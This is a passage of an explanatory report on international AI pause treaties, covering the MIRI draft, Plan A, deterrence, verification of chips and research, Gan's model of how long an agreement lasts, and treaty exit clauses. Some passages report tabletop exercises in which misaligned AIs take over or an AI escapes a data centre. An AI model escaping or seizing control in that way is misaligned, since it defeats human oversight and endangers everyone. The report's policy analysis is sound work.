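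Critics object that such a treaty would give governments dangerous powers of surveillance. Officials would track chips, watch training runs and interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. They also point out that states already inspect nuclear plants and restrict what nuclear scientists publish. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since researchers in almost every science now use machine learning. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming would see the surveillance as harmful and without benefit.

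### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is a story about how the next fourteen years could go well. In the story, the American government makes wise choices, while other governments behave as the writers think they really would. In its announcement, the AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation and says that without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. The main steps are:

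- **2029.** A new American president offers China a deal, and China accepts.
- **2030.** Countries have declared their chips and halted new training while they negotiate, and monitoring equipment is ready.
- **Early 2030s.** Training resumes in monitored data centres. The United States and China set a ceiling on how capable models may be, and raise it together.
- **Mid-2030s.** They pause when AI reaches the level of the best human experts.
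- **2040.** Once researchers are confident that they can make AI safe, development continues to superintelligence.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Existing companies would still train the models and sell access to them, but they would have to publish their research methods so that rivals and outside scientists could look for dangers or hidden biases. Customers' conversations and model weights would stay private. Each side would also be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed.

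During the pause, huge numbers of expert-level AIs would work on safety research inside secured data centres, with AIs from other companies and countries watching them. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says he doubts that human researchers could solve the safety problem alone in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could solve it in a few years. If it took longer, governments could extend the pause.

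If this plan's economic forecasts are right, the usual objection that a slowdown would forfeit AI's benefits has little force against it. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, and a public dividend supports the rest. Those forecasts are among the most doubtful parts of the plan. Even Zvi, who is broadly sympathetic, thinks they are too optimistic, although he believes the plan could still work with much slower growth.

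### What China would gain

China has an obvious reason to accept Plan A, because it is behind and the deal would enforce a near tie. For the same reason, many American officials would probably refuse. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead among the drawbacks of their own draft.

The two governments would also have to limit economic growth, since a small difference would soon upset the balance. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. In ten years the American economy would gain on China's by a factor of

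(2.5 / 2)^10 ≈ 9.3

In the scenario, countries therefore agree that none of them may more than double its economy in a year.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since Chinese developers would have less to copy in the meantime. A slowdown would then set America back less, but the agreement would still let China catch up. The agreement's designers intend this because they don't want any country or company to dominate. An American who fears Chinese power more than uncontrolled AI has good reason to reject both designs.

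One critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario calls it only half a deal, because it describes in detail how the two sides would watch and threaten each other but says little about how they would make decisions. This gap is serious because American and Chinese officials would repeatedly have to agree on whether to raise the ceiling and which algorithms to ban, and a deadlock could end the deal just as cheating would. The MIRI draft would require fewer such decisions, since its main limits could stay unchanged for years.

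The project's members put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%, and he compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### Why Plan A's authors reject a complete stop

The AI Futures Project calls a complete shutdown of AI development "Plan S". Its members have some sympathy for the idea but expect the treaty establishing it to collapse within years or decades. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about thirty years, until Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If a shutdown ended like that, countries would resume the AI race, perhaps in a more hostile world and with little new safety research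 done in the meantime.

These are only two examples, and the Montreal Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention have lasted longer. But the nuclear deals are the closer comparison for an AI pause, because each side feared that the other would gain a military advantage.

Another reason to keep advancing AI is that a country could develop it in secret. The scenario assumes that a country could hide about 1.5% of its chips, and the project calculates that a secret effort of that size would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. Governments following Plan A could raise the ceiling fast enough to stay ahead of the secret effort, whereas under a full stop it would eventually have the best AI in the world. Alexander also counts the other dangers people face while they wait, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, as a reason not to stop completely.

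The project would prefer a complete stop if the treaty looked stable, and if building more capable AI early in the deal did little for safety or added more danger than it removed. Kokotajlo says he might switch to a shutdown if it turned out to be politically easier than Plan A. He says officials in Washington can tell him what is possible today but are bad at predicting what will be possible after a few more years of AI progress.

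He also has some evidence from tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments, companies and AIs. The project has run about a hundred, and roughly ten of them began with an informal American–Chinese agreement to try Plan A. Those ten went better on average. But in about two games, governments restricted compute, which left so few researchers able to work with advanced AI that safety research made little progress. A new American administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. In another game, researchers solved the safety problem, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader. The exercises are useful for finding ways a plan could fail, but they are poor evidence of how often it would, since the people who designed the plan also designed the games.

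Although one design is called "stop" and the other "slow down", both include a long pause that their proponents expect to end. Scher and colleagues would pause below today's frontier, because early AGIs might be too weak to solve the safety problem or too untrustworthy to help. The AI Futures Project would pause much later, because it thinks such systems would be controllable and would do most of the safety work.

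### A lasting prohibition

Some people want a ban with no planned restart. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre argues that AI becomes most dangerous when it combines high intelligence, generality and the ability to act on its own. Systems with only one or two of these qualities could still do much of what people want from AI. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes can help find medicines without being able to run a company. He would therefore prohibit AGI as well as superintelligence and encourage AI that people use as a tool.

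Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train today's models without being able to read or set their goals, and that a mistake with a superintelligence would leave nobody to correct it. On this view, a treaty with a fixed end date would commit states to taking the same risk later, whether or not anyone had learned how to build a superintelligence safely.

According to Zvi, Soares nevertheless calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen. Soares doubts that it would work as written. He thinks people working with AIs on safety would probably settle on wrong answers when the honest conclusion was to give up on anything like present methods. He hopes that attempting Plan A would produce enough warnings to persuade leaders to shut everything down.

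A lasting ban gives up the most benefits, because tools might never match what a safe superintelligence could do for medicine. How much this matters depends largely on the size of the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is close to certain with present methods, so they could favour a ban even under Bostrom's 97% threshold. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the risk at around 10%. Someone who shares that estimate needs a different reason for a lasting ban, such as the value of future generations or the lack of public consent.

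### Deterrence without a treaty

Governments might also restrain each other without an agreement. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction. They named it after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. They argued that if one country seemed close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, for example by hacking its data centres or, at worst, bombing them. Expecting this, no leading country would try to dominate.

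Hendrycks and his co-authors think this situation may already exist but that keeping it stable requires care. They want governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them. They also want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists.

Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists the main objections from critics at MIRI, the RAND research institute and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Rivals may not be able to see how far a project has progressed, nobody has defined what would justify an attack, and sabotage could escalate into war. An example with invented numbers shows how the first two problems combine. Suppose a country would lose 100 if its rival gained a decisive lead, and expects to lose 20 if it attacks the rival's data centres. It does better to attack once it thinks the chance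 of that lead exceeds 20%. If the rival privately knows the chance is only 5%, but the country's spies put it at 25%, the rival carries on without expecting an attack and the country attacks.

Nuclear deterrence is less vulnerable to such mistakes because a country retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. Here a country would have to strike first, based on a forecast. Sabotage also might not work for long. Tom Davidson of Forethought worries that under Plan A, a cheater could copy its model and algorithms out of a data centre just before the other side destroyed it, and the same could happen without a treaty.

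Deterrence would also do nothing about a dangerous system that no rival saw as a bid for dominance. Still, both treaty designs depend on some form of deterrence, because their members must be able to stop a country that breaks the rules. The advantage of a treaty is that both sides know beforehand what counts as a breach.

| Approach | Who has to agree | What it limits | Response to a breach | Planned end |
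|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The United States and China, then nearly every country | Training above 10^24 operations, and research towards superintelligence | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | When members judge the danger has passed, possibly after decades |
| Plan A | The United States and China, then others with major AI programmes or chip industries | How capable AI may be, under a ceiling that rises in steps | Destruction of data centres built since the deal | About 2040, or later if safety research needs more time |
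| Lasting ban | Every country able to build the forbidden systems | Superintelligence and, for Aguirre, AGI | Left to the treaty | None |
| Mutual assured AI malfunction | Nobody | Any project that a rival finds threatening enough | Sabotage | None |

### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments are discussing much weaker measures than any of these treaties. In September, Trump ruled out slowing down and brought together leading AI executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

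On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The text, given in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that they also promised ways to shut systems down, but that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the document is too weak. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the United States and China, the two governments that a pause would need most.

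Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to create within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The summit's declaration mainly called for investment in AI in poorer countries, whose governments worry about being left out as well as about safety. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries need common methods for evaluating and verifying the risks of frontier AI (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

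Britain hopes to make progress through the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported this ambition on the day of the Paris Call. On November 30, 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI" that Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Like the Paris Call, the proposed compact does not include a pause.

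These measures could still be a beginning. Scher and colleagues propose to build up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and steps to build confidence, and shared incident warnings would fit the early stages well. But ordinary diplomacy is slow. Governments discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before agreeing to start developing rules, according to "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts now have two years to draft the rules, and nobody has decided whether they will be binding. Plan A's timetable allows about three years from now to reach the deal.

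A serious accident might speed up an agreement. In many of the AI Futures Project's exercises, leaders let the race continue until something frightened them, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, and then quickly agreed to shut everything down. They usually acted too late. In three or four exercises, most of the world's data centres had closed under an international agreement, but the United States or China was still running a secret project on smuggled chips.

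## Checking a pause and how long it can last

Governments need ways to check compliance before they can rely on a pause. A treaty that closes most of the world's data centres won't stop a secret project that uses smuggled chips unless somebody finds the project. Most proposals for checking start with chips because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains, large-scale AI development needs physical equipment that outsiders can detect and count, while data and algorithms are easy to copy.

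*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspectors' work into three tasks: finding the chips that already exist, keeping track of new ones, and making sure that monitored chips do only what the agreement allows.

### Finding and counting chips

Nuclear inspections provide a model for the first task. Under non-proliferation treaties, states declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and inspectors check that nobody is using it for weapons (Baker, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023). In an AI pause, each country would declare its chips and data centres, and foreign inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed access (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024).

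Officials would compare the declarations with sales records, electricity use and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has already used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. But Epoch has identified the buildings that house just 15% of the chips, partly because it looked only for large sites.

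Plan A assumes that governments could trace 98.5% of chips, since they can demand records that researchers never see. The untraced 1.5% of today's total would be about 300,000 chips. Even that figure looks too low given the scale of smuggling. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If China joined a pause, its government might declare all of them, but American inspectors would have no export records to check the declaration against.

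Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to become impossible before the other two. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model will need fewer chips, and inspectors would have to find a small computer room among a huge number of ordinary buildings.

New chips are easier to track because their production depends on a few companies. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the final packaging. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data centre. If tracking worked, no new chips could reach a hidden site, so inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

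Some of this already happens. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes American rules from January 2026 that require chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and send chips to an outside laboratory for testing. Congress is also considering a Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify where advanced chips are. The semiconductor industry's association called the requirement "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

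### Confirming what the chips are doing

Because existing models would stay in use, inspectors must be able to tell a chip that is answering questions from one that is helping to train a new model. One method is to slow the links between groups of, say, 128 chips. Another is for a data centre to account for its chips' working hours. If a forbidden training run needs a million chip-hours and the centre can prove how it used all but 50,000 of its chip-hours, the run can't have taken place there.

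Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to prove this without revealing trade secrets:

1. Devices attached to a data centre's cables record the traffic between its machines.
2. The owner keeps the records. Inspectors receive only a digital fingerprint of each one, which would no longer match if anybody changed the record.
3. Inspectors pick some fingerprints at random, and the owner has to produce the matching records.
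4. Isolated computers repeat the recorded work and report only whether it followed the rules.

Inspectors can check a small sample because a forbidden project would leave many records. With invented numbers, suppose it leaves 5,000 and inspectors check one record in a thousand. The chance that they pick at least one of the 5,000 is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99%

A faulty chip can also cause a mismatch, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand how to investigate mismatches. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The design exists only as a working draft, although other researchers are developing parts of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, describes a device that takes the fingerprints.

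Meters built into the chips would take longer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. The total is five and a half to eight years, but Plan A's deal is about three years away. A pause that began then would have to rely on inspectors and on equipment added to existing data centres. That equipment would take one or two years to develop, according to *Introducing Plan A*. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it.

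Governments could start preparing to check an agreement before they reach one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing verification tools on export controls first, and the Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of checking an agreement.

### Why research is harder to check

Limits on research are harder to check than limits on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 ways to enforce such limits. The main difficulty is that research needs little equipment. About half of the new methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

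Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Inspectors could review the code for any training on monitored chips and look for unfamiliar methods, which would make it hard for a secret project to use its discoveries at scale.

Making the research illegal would also deter most people from doing it. Scher guesses that the total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, ten years of illegal research would achieve what now takes between five weeks and a year. But that guess assumes that people do the work. Once AI can do it, a secret project needs only chips and a capable model, so limits on research are much easier to check if they begin before then.

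Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are probably the best ways to find secret AI projects, as long as those projects still need people. The American financial regulator gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could offer similar rewards for reporting secret AI projects, along with asylum for informants and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets them interview staff at chemical plants. That treaty also allows members to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so, and such a right is of limited use if governments are reluctant to use it.

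| Task | Ready or nearly ready | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Finding existing chips | Declarations, sales records, site visits, satellite images | Reliable ways to find small hidden sites |
| Tracking new chips | Factory inspections, checks on customers | Chips that securely report their location |
| Confirming what chips do | Resident inspectors, cameras, operators' records | Trusted recording devices, meters inside chips |
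| Checking research | Whistleblowers, interviews, signed statements from staff | Automatic code review that both sides trust |

Critics of Plan A have called its chip rules a global surveillance state. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax similarly. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and most people hardly notice. The comparison is fair for AI chips, because a few large companies make them and the buyers are mostly large companies. It is much less reassuring about research, where Scher's list includes monitoring software on scientists' work computers and official review before publication.

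### Why catching up takes twelve months

Even good inspectors need time to discover a secret advance, in which one party resumes development in breach of the agreement. The response window is the time the other party has to act after the advance begins. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this window changes during a pause.

In the model, one country leads and another follows six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, which is picking up the leader's methods. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month and initially provides 81% of the follower's progress.

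If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, one might expect the follower to draw level in six months. It takes 12, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. A simplified version shows the effect. Call the gap 100 points, so that a follower six months behind is moving at 16.7 points a month. Copying provides 13.3 of these and its own research 3.4. When half the gap is left, copying provides only 6.6 points a month, and near the end almost all progress comes from the follower's own research. The follower covers the first 50 points in just under four months and needs another eight for the rest. The general formula is

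catch-up time = ln(1 + copying ÷ own research) ÷ share of the gap copied each month

which here gives ln(1 + 13.3 / 3.4) / 0.133 ≈ 12 months.

The six and the 12 are judgments that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, not findings. Gan calculated how much copying would make them consistent. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

### Why agreements have a clock

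If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same and both can continue safety research. Gan starts from a dangerous scenario in which a full-speed race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A 12-month joint pause cuts that risk to 27%, and a 36-month pause cuts it to 2.3%. These reductions assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, even a 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79%.

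The response window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. With this growing compute overhang, a follower that cheats later can do research faster and reach the leader's frozen level sooner. If compute doubles every six months and research speed doubles every year, as Gan assumes, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two, even though neither country's AI has improved.

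To find out when this would break an agreement, Gan gives each outcome a value. For each country, a joint pause is worth 2.5, cheating successfully 3.2, and racing 1.0. A cheat whom the other side catches in time ends up in a race. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p

Once p reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or 32%, this is no better than the 2.5 from complying. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they would probably miss it, but at that threshold a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

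A joint pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. In Gan's example, that buys enough monitoring to discover a secret advance after 18 months on average. The chance of discovering it within w months is 1 − e^(−w/18), which reaches 32% when w is 6.89. After month 18.9, the follower can catch up in less than 6.89 months, and effective monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

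| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring cost for each country | Within the limit of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

### What would make an agreement last longer

Countries can extend the agreement by making monitoring cheaper or cooperation more valuable. Suppose the treaty also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and that inspectors can verify this. The follower's AI then becomes safer, which raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

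| Change to Gan's main example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month the agreement works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Equal rivals, where a 12-month lead is decisive | 6.89 | 12.4 |
| Matched safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | 13.79 | Never starts |

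If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement in Gan's example does not fail at month 31.8, because only 4.2 months of the 36-month pause remain by then, too few for the follower to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the beginning, because an agreement would then require the follower to take at least 13.79 months to catch up, and it takes only 12.

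Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring without data, so the 18.9 months is not a forecast. The cost also leaves out the military and commercial secrets that inspections might expose, which could worry governments more than the expense. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it held in every variation Gan tried that had a window to begin with and follows directly from the growth of compute.

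The size of the lead also matters a great deal. If the follower relied on copying to the same extent, Raschka's estimated lead of three months would give a catch-up time of about six months, less than the 6.89 months that Gan's example requires.

### Could Plan A's pause last five years?

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would not be enough to sustain a pause that long. If Gan's equations are extended to a longer pause, the follower's catch-up time falls to 3.45 months after roughly three years.

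But compute would grow more slowly under Plan A. Davidson's figure of 100-fold growth between 2033 and 2040 means doubling about once a year. At that rate, a rough calculation with Gan's equations suggests that an agreement would last about three years at the original monitoring cost and about six at half that cost. Five years therefore looks possible if monitoring is cheap and governments limit the growth of compute. However, Plan A aims to make the two countries nearly equal, and Gan finds that agreements end sooner in that case.

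Good chip tracking could further delay the point at which a secret project overtakes a paused leader. Gan assumes that a secret project benefits from all the growth in its country's compute. If every new chip goes to a monitored data centre, the project has only the chips it hid at the start, and these wear out. The AI Futures Project relies on this when it expects a secret intelligence explosion to take more than a decade. Gan's follower has an easier goal than an intelligence explosion, since it only has to pass the leader's frozen level. The risk of being overtaken is therefore most worrying if a country could secretly misuse its declared data centres, so a long pause depends heavily on the recording devices that engineers are still developing.

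Being overtaken may also matter less than Gan assumes in the main example. If the follower cheated from the first day and nobody noticed for 36 months, it would pass the leader's frozen level. But the leader would still be the first to build AI better than the top human experts, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The follower's temporary lead is decisive only if it can use that lead before then, such as for a cyberattack.

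Deterrence also requires that the leader would restart after catching the follower cheating. If both governments believed that a race carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would at first do better to keep waiting, and the follower would know it. In that version of the model, the threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the agreement works only from then until month 10.4.

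## Ending a pause

Even a pause that inspectors can verify has to end at some point, unless its members want a permanent ban. Governments would need to agree on how to end it before they signed. A state that saw no way out might refuse to join, or might join and then cheat when it changed its mind. If the ending is badly planned, developers could all start racing again at once, with the compute overhang that built up during the pause. Plan A's restart in 2040, for example, depends on researchers being confident that they can make AI safe, and somebody would have to decide when that condition was met.

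The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares a treaty's exit clause to an insurance policy. States join more readily, and accept stricter duties, if they can leave a treaty that turns out badly. But if leaving is too easy, members quit when the duties become inconvenient, and if it is too hard, the negotiations may fail or members may break the rules instead of leaving. Most treaties with exit clauses seem to last. Of 5,416 multilateral treaties that Helfer examined, only 191, or 3.5%, lost a member between 1945 and 2004. But few of those treaties required states to give up anything as valuable as frontier AI.

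### How earlier treaties end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties as possible templates. None contains a test for when the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end for all members. Their final clauses deal mainly with members who want to leave early.

| Treaty | Planned length | Notice for leaving | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
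| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years, after which the treaty ends for everyone | Japan |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later made indefinite | Three months | North Korea, though many states reject its withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
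| Vienna Convention on ozone (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | No end date | One year, after the first four years | Nobody |
| START (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months | Nobody |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, with up to five more | Three months | Nobody, but Russia suspended its participation |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | One year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
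| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | One year | Nobody |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X requires three.)

Most of these treaties restrict things that their supporters never expect to become safe, so their negotiators didn't need a test for when to lift the restrictions. Members of an AI pause would need one, because many of them hope to build the restricted technology later.

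### Four tests for a condition

A relaxation condition is a term in an agreement that loosens the agreement's limits once it is met. Finke assumes the limit is a cap on the compute in a single training run, as in the MIRI draft. Loosening it then means raising the cap, and raising it high enough amounts to ending the agreement.

Finke judges each possible condition by four tests. Accuracy is whether meeting the condition means the danger has passed, even if companies do all they can to satisfy its wording. Verifiability is whether all members can tell, from evidence they trust, that the condition holds. Sovereignty is how free each state remains to leave if its view of AI changes. Precedent is whether states have used something similar successfully. Finke considers accuracy the most important, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about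 as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No way to relax the limits | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed term | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A right to leave after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
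| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Conditions that members set later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgments, and some are debatable. For example, Finke gives the absence of incidents a high grade for verifiability but also says it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm.

### No exit, a fixed term or a right to leave

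An agreement with no relaxation condition would suit people who want a lasting ban, though the members could still end it if they all agreed. Leaving alone would be harder. Helfer (2019) notes in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* that, under international law, members are presumed to have no right to withdraw from a treaty without an exit clause. A state can still appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That is doubtful, since the negotiators would almost certainly have foreseen it. The larger drawback is that any one member could keep the restrictions in place after the danger had passed.

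A fixed term is simple, and states often choose one when the future is unclear. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of international agreements and found that greater uncertainty makes a fixed term more likely. But a fixed term ends whether or not AI has become safe. Developers who expect the limits to lapse can also prepare in advance, as Japan did under the Washington Naval Treaty. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the treaty, and its navy used the next two years to design the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size. Construction began in 1937, within a year of the treaty's end.

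Many arms-control treaties let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The state usually has to give its reasons, but it decides whether the events are serious enough. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush cited possible missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue states", none of which were parties to the treaty. Members of an AI agreement could likewise withdraw if a country that never signed began to catch up.

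A right to withdraw also gives states something to bargain with, because they can revoke a notice before it takes effect. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one more day had to pass.

Trade agreements offer a milder alternative, an escape clause that lets a country break a rule for a while if it accepts an agreed penalty. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2003) finds in a model that such clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable. They would work less well for AI. A country can remove a temporary tariff, but if it trained a forbidden model for a year, its researchers would keep what they had learned.

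### How much notice to require

Finke recommends a four-month notice period for leaving an AI agreement. Finke considers a case in which a country outside the agreement has enough chips to train a model at the agreement's cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, though the quickest gigawatt-scale centre now planned is due to take 12. If a member gives notice when construction starts, it will be free to train larger models by the time the centre opens.

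That calculation allows no time for members to discover the construction or decide how to respond. If they discover it after two months and debate for another month, their notice will expire three months after the centre opens. They would still have some slack, because the newcomer would need time to train its model.

Four months also makes sense only if the cap is near today's frontier. MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations is much lower. A chip that does 10^15 useful operations a second does about 10^22 in four months, so roughly 95 chips could reach the cap in that time:

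10^24 / (10^15 × 10.5 million seconds) ≈ 95

Nobody needs to build a data centre for 95 chips, so construction would give little or no warning.

A four-month notice period is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. Helfer reports that 12 months and six months are the most common periods. States tend to require longer notice where members are tempted to cheat, as they would be in an AI pause. Long notice may also attract members, because it reassures each of them that the others can't leave suddenly. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, though such agreements were rare.

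MIRI's draft agreement would require a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and would limit what it could gain by doing so. During that year, the state would have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still act against it, including with military force. MIRI admits that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. It therefore suggests further safeguards for governments that want them, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

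The four-month notice period protects members from an outsider that is catching up, while the one-year period protects them from each other. The shorter period is therefore hard to justify if nearly every country able to build frontier AI has joined. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

### Deciding when AI is safe enough

Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI, is the only option with a high grade for accuracy. Members could appoint a council of experts and loosen the limits when it approved. They might ask the council to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, and end the agreement once the two estimates were close. But governments might disagree with the experts about how much risk to accept, or care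 more about unemployment than about AI escaping control. Some would be reluctant to let a council decide.

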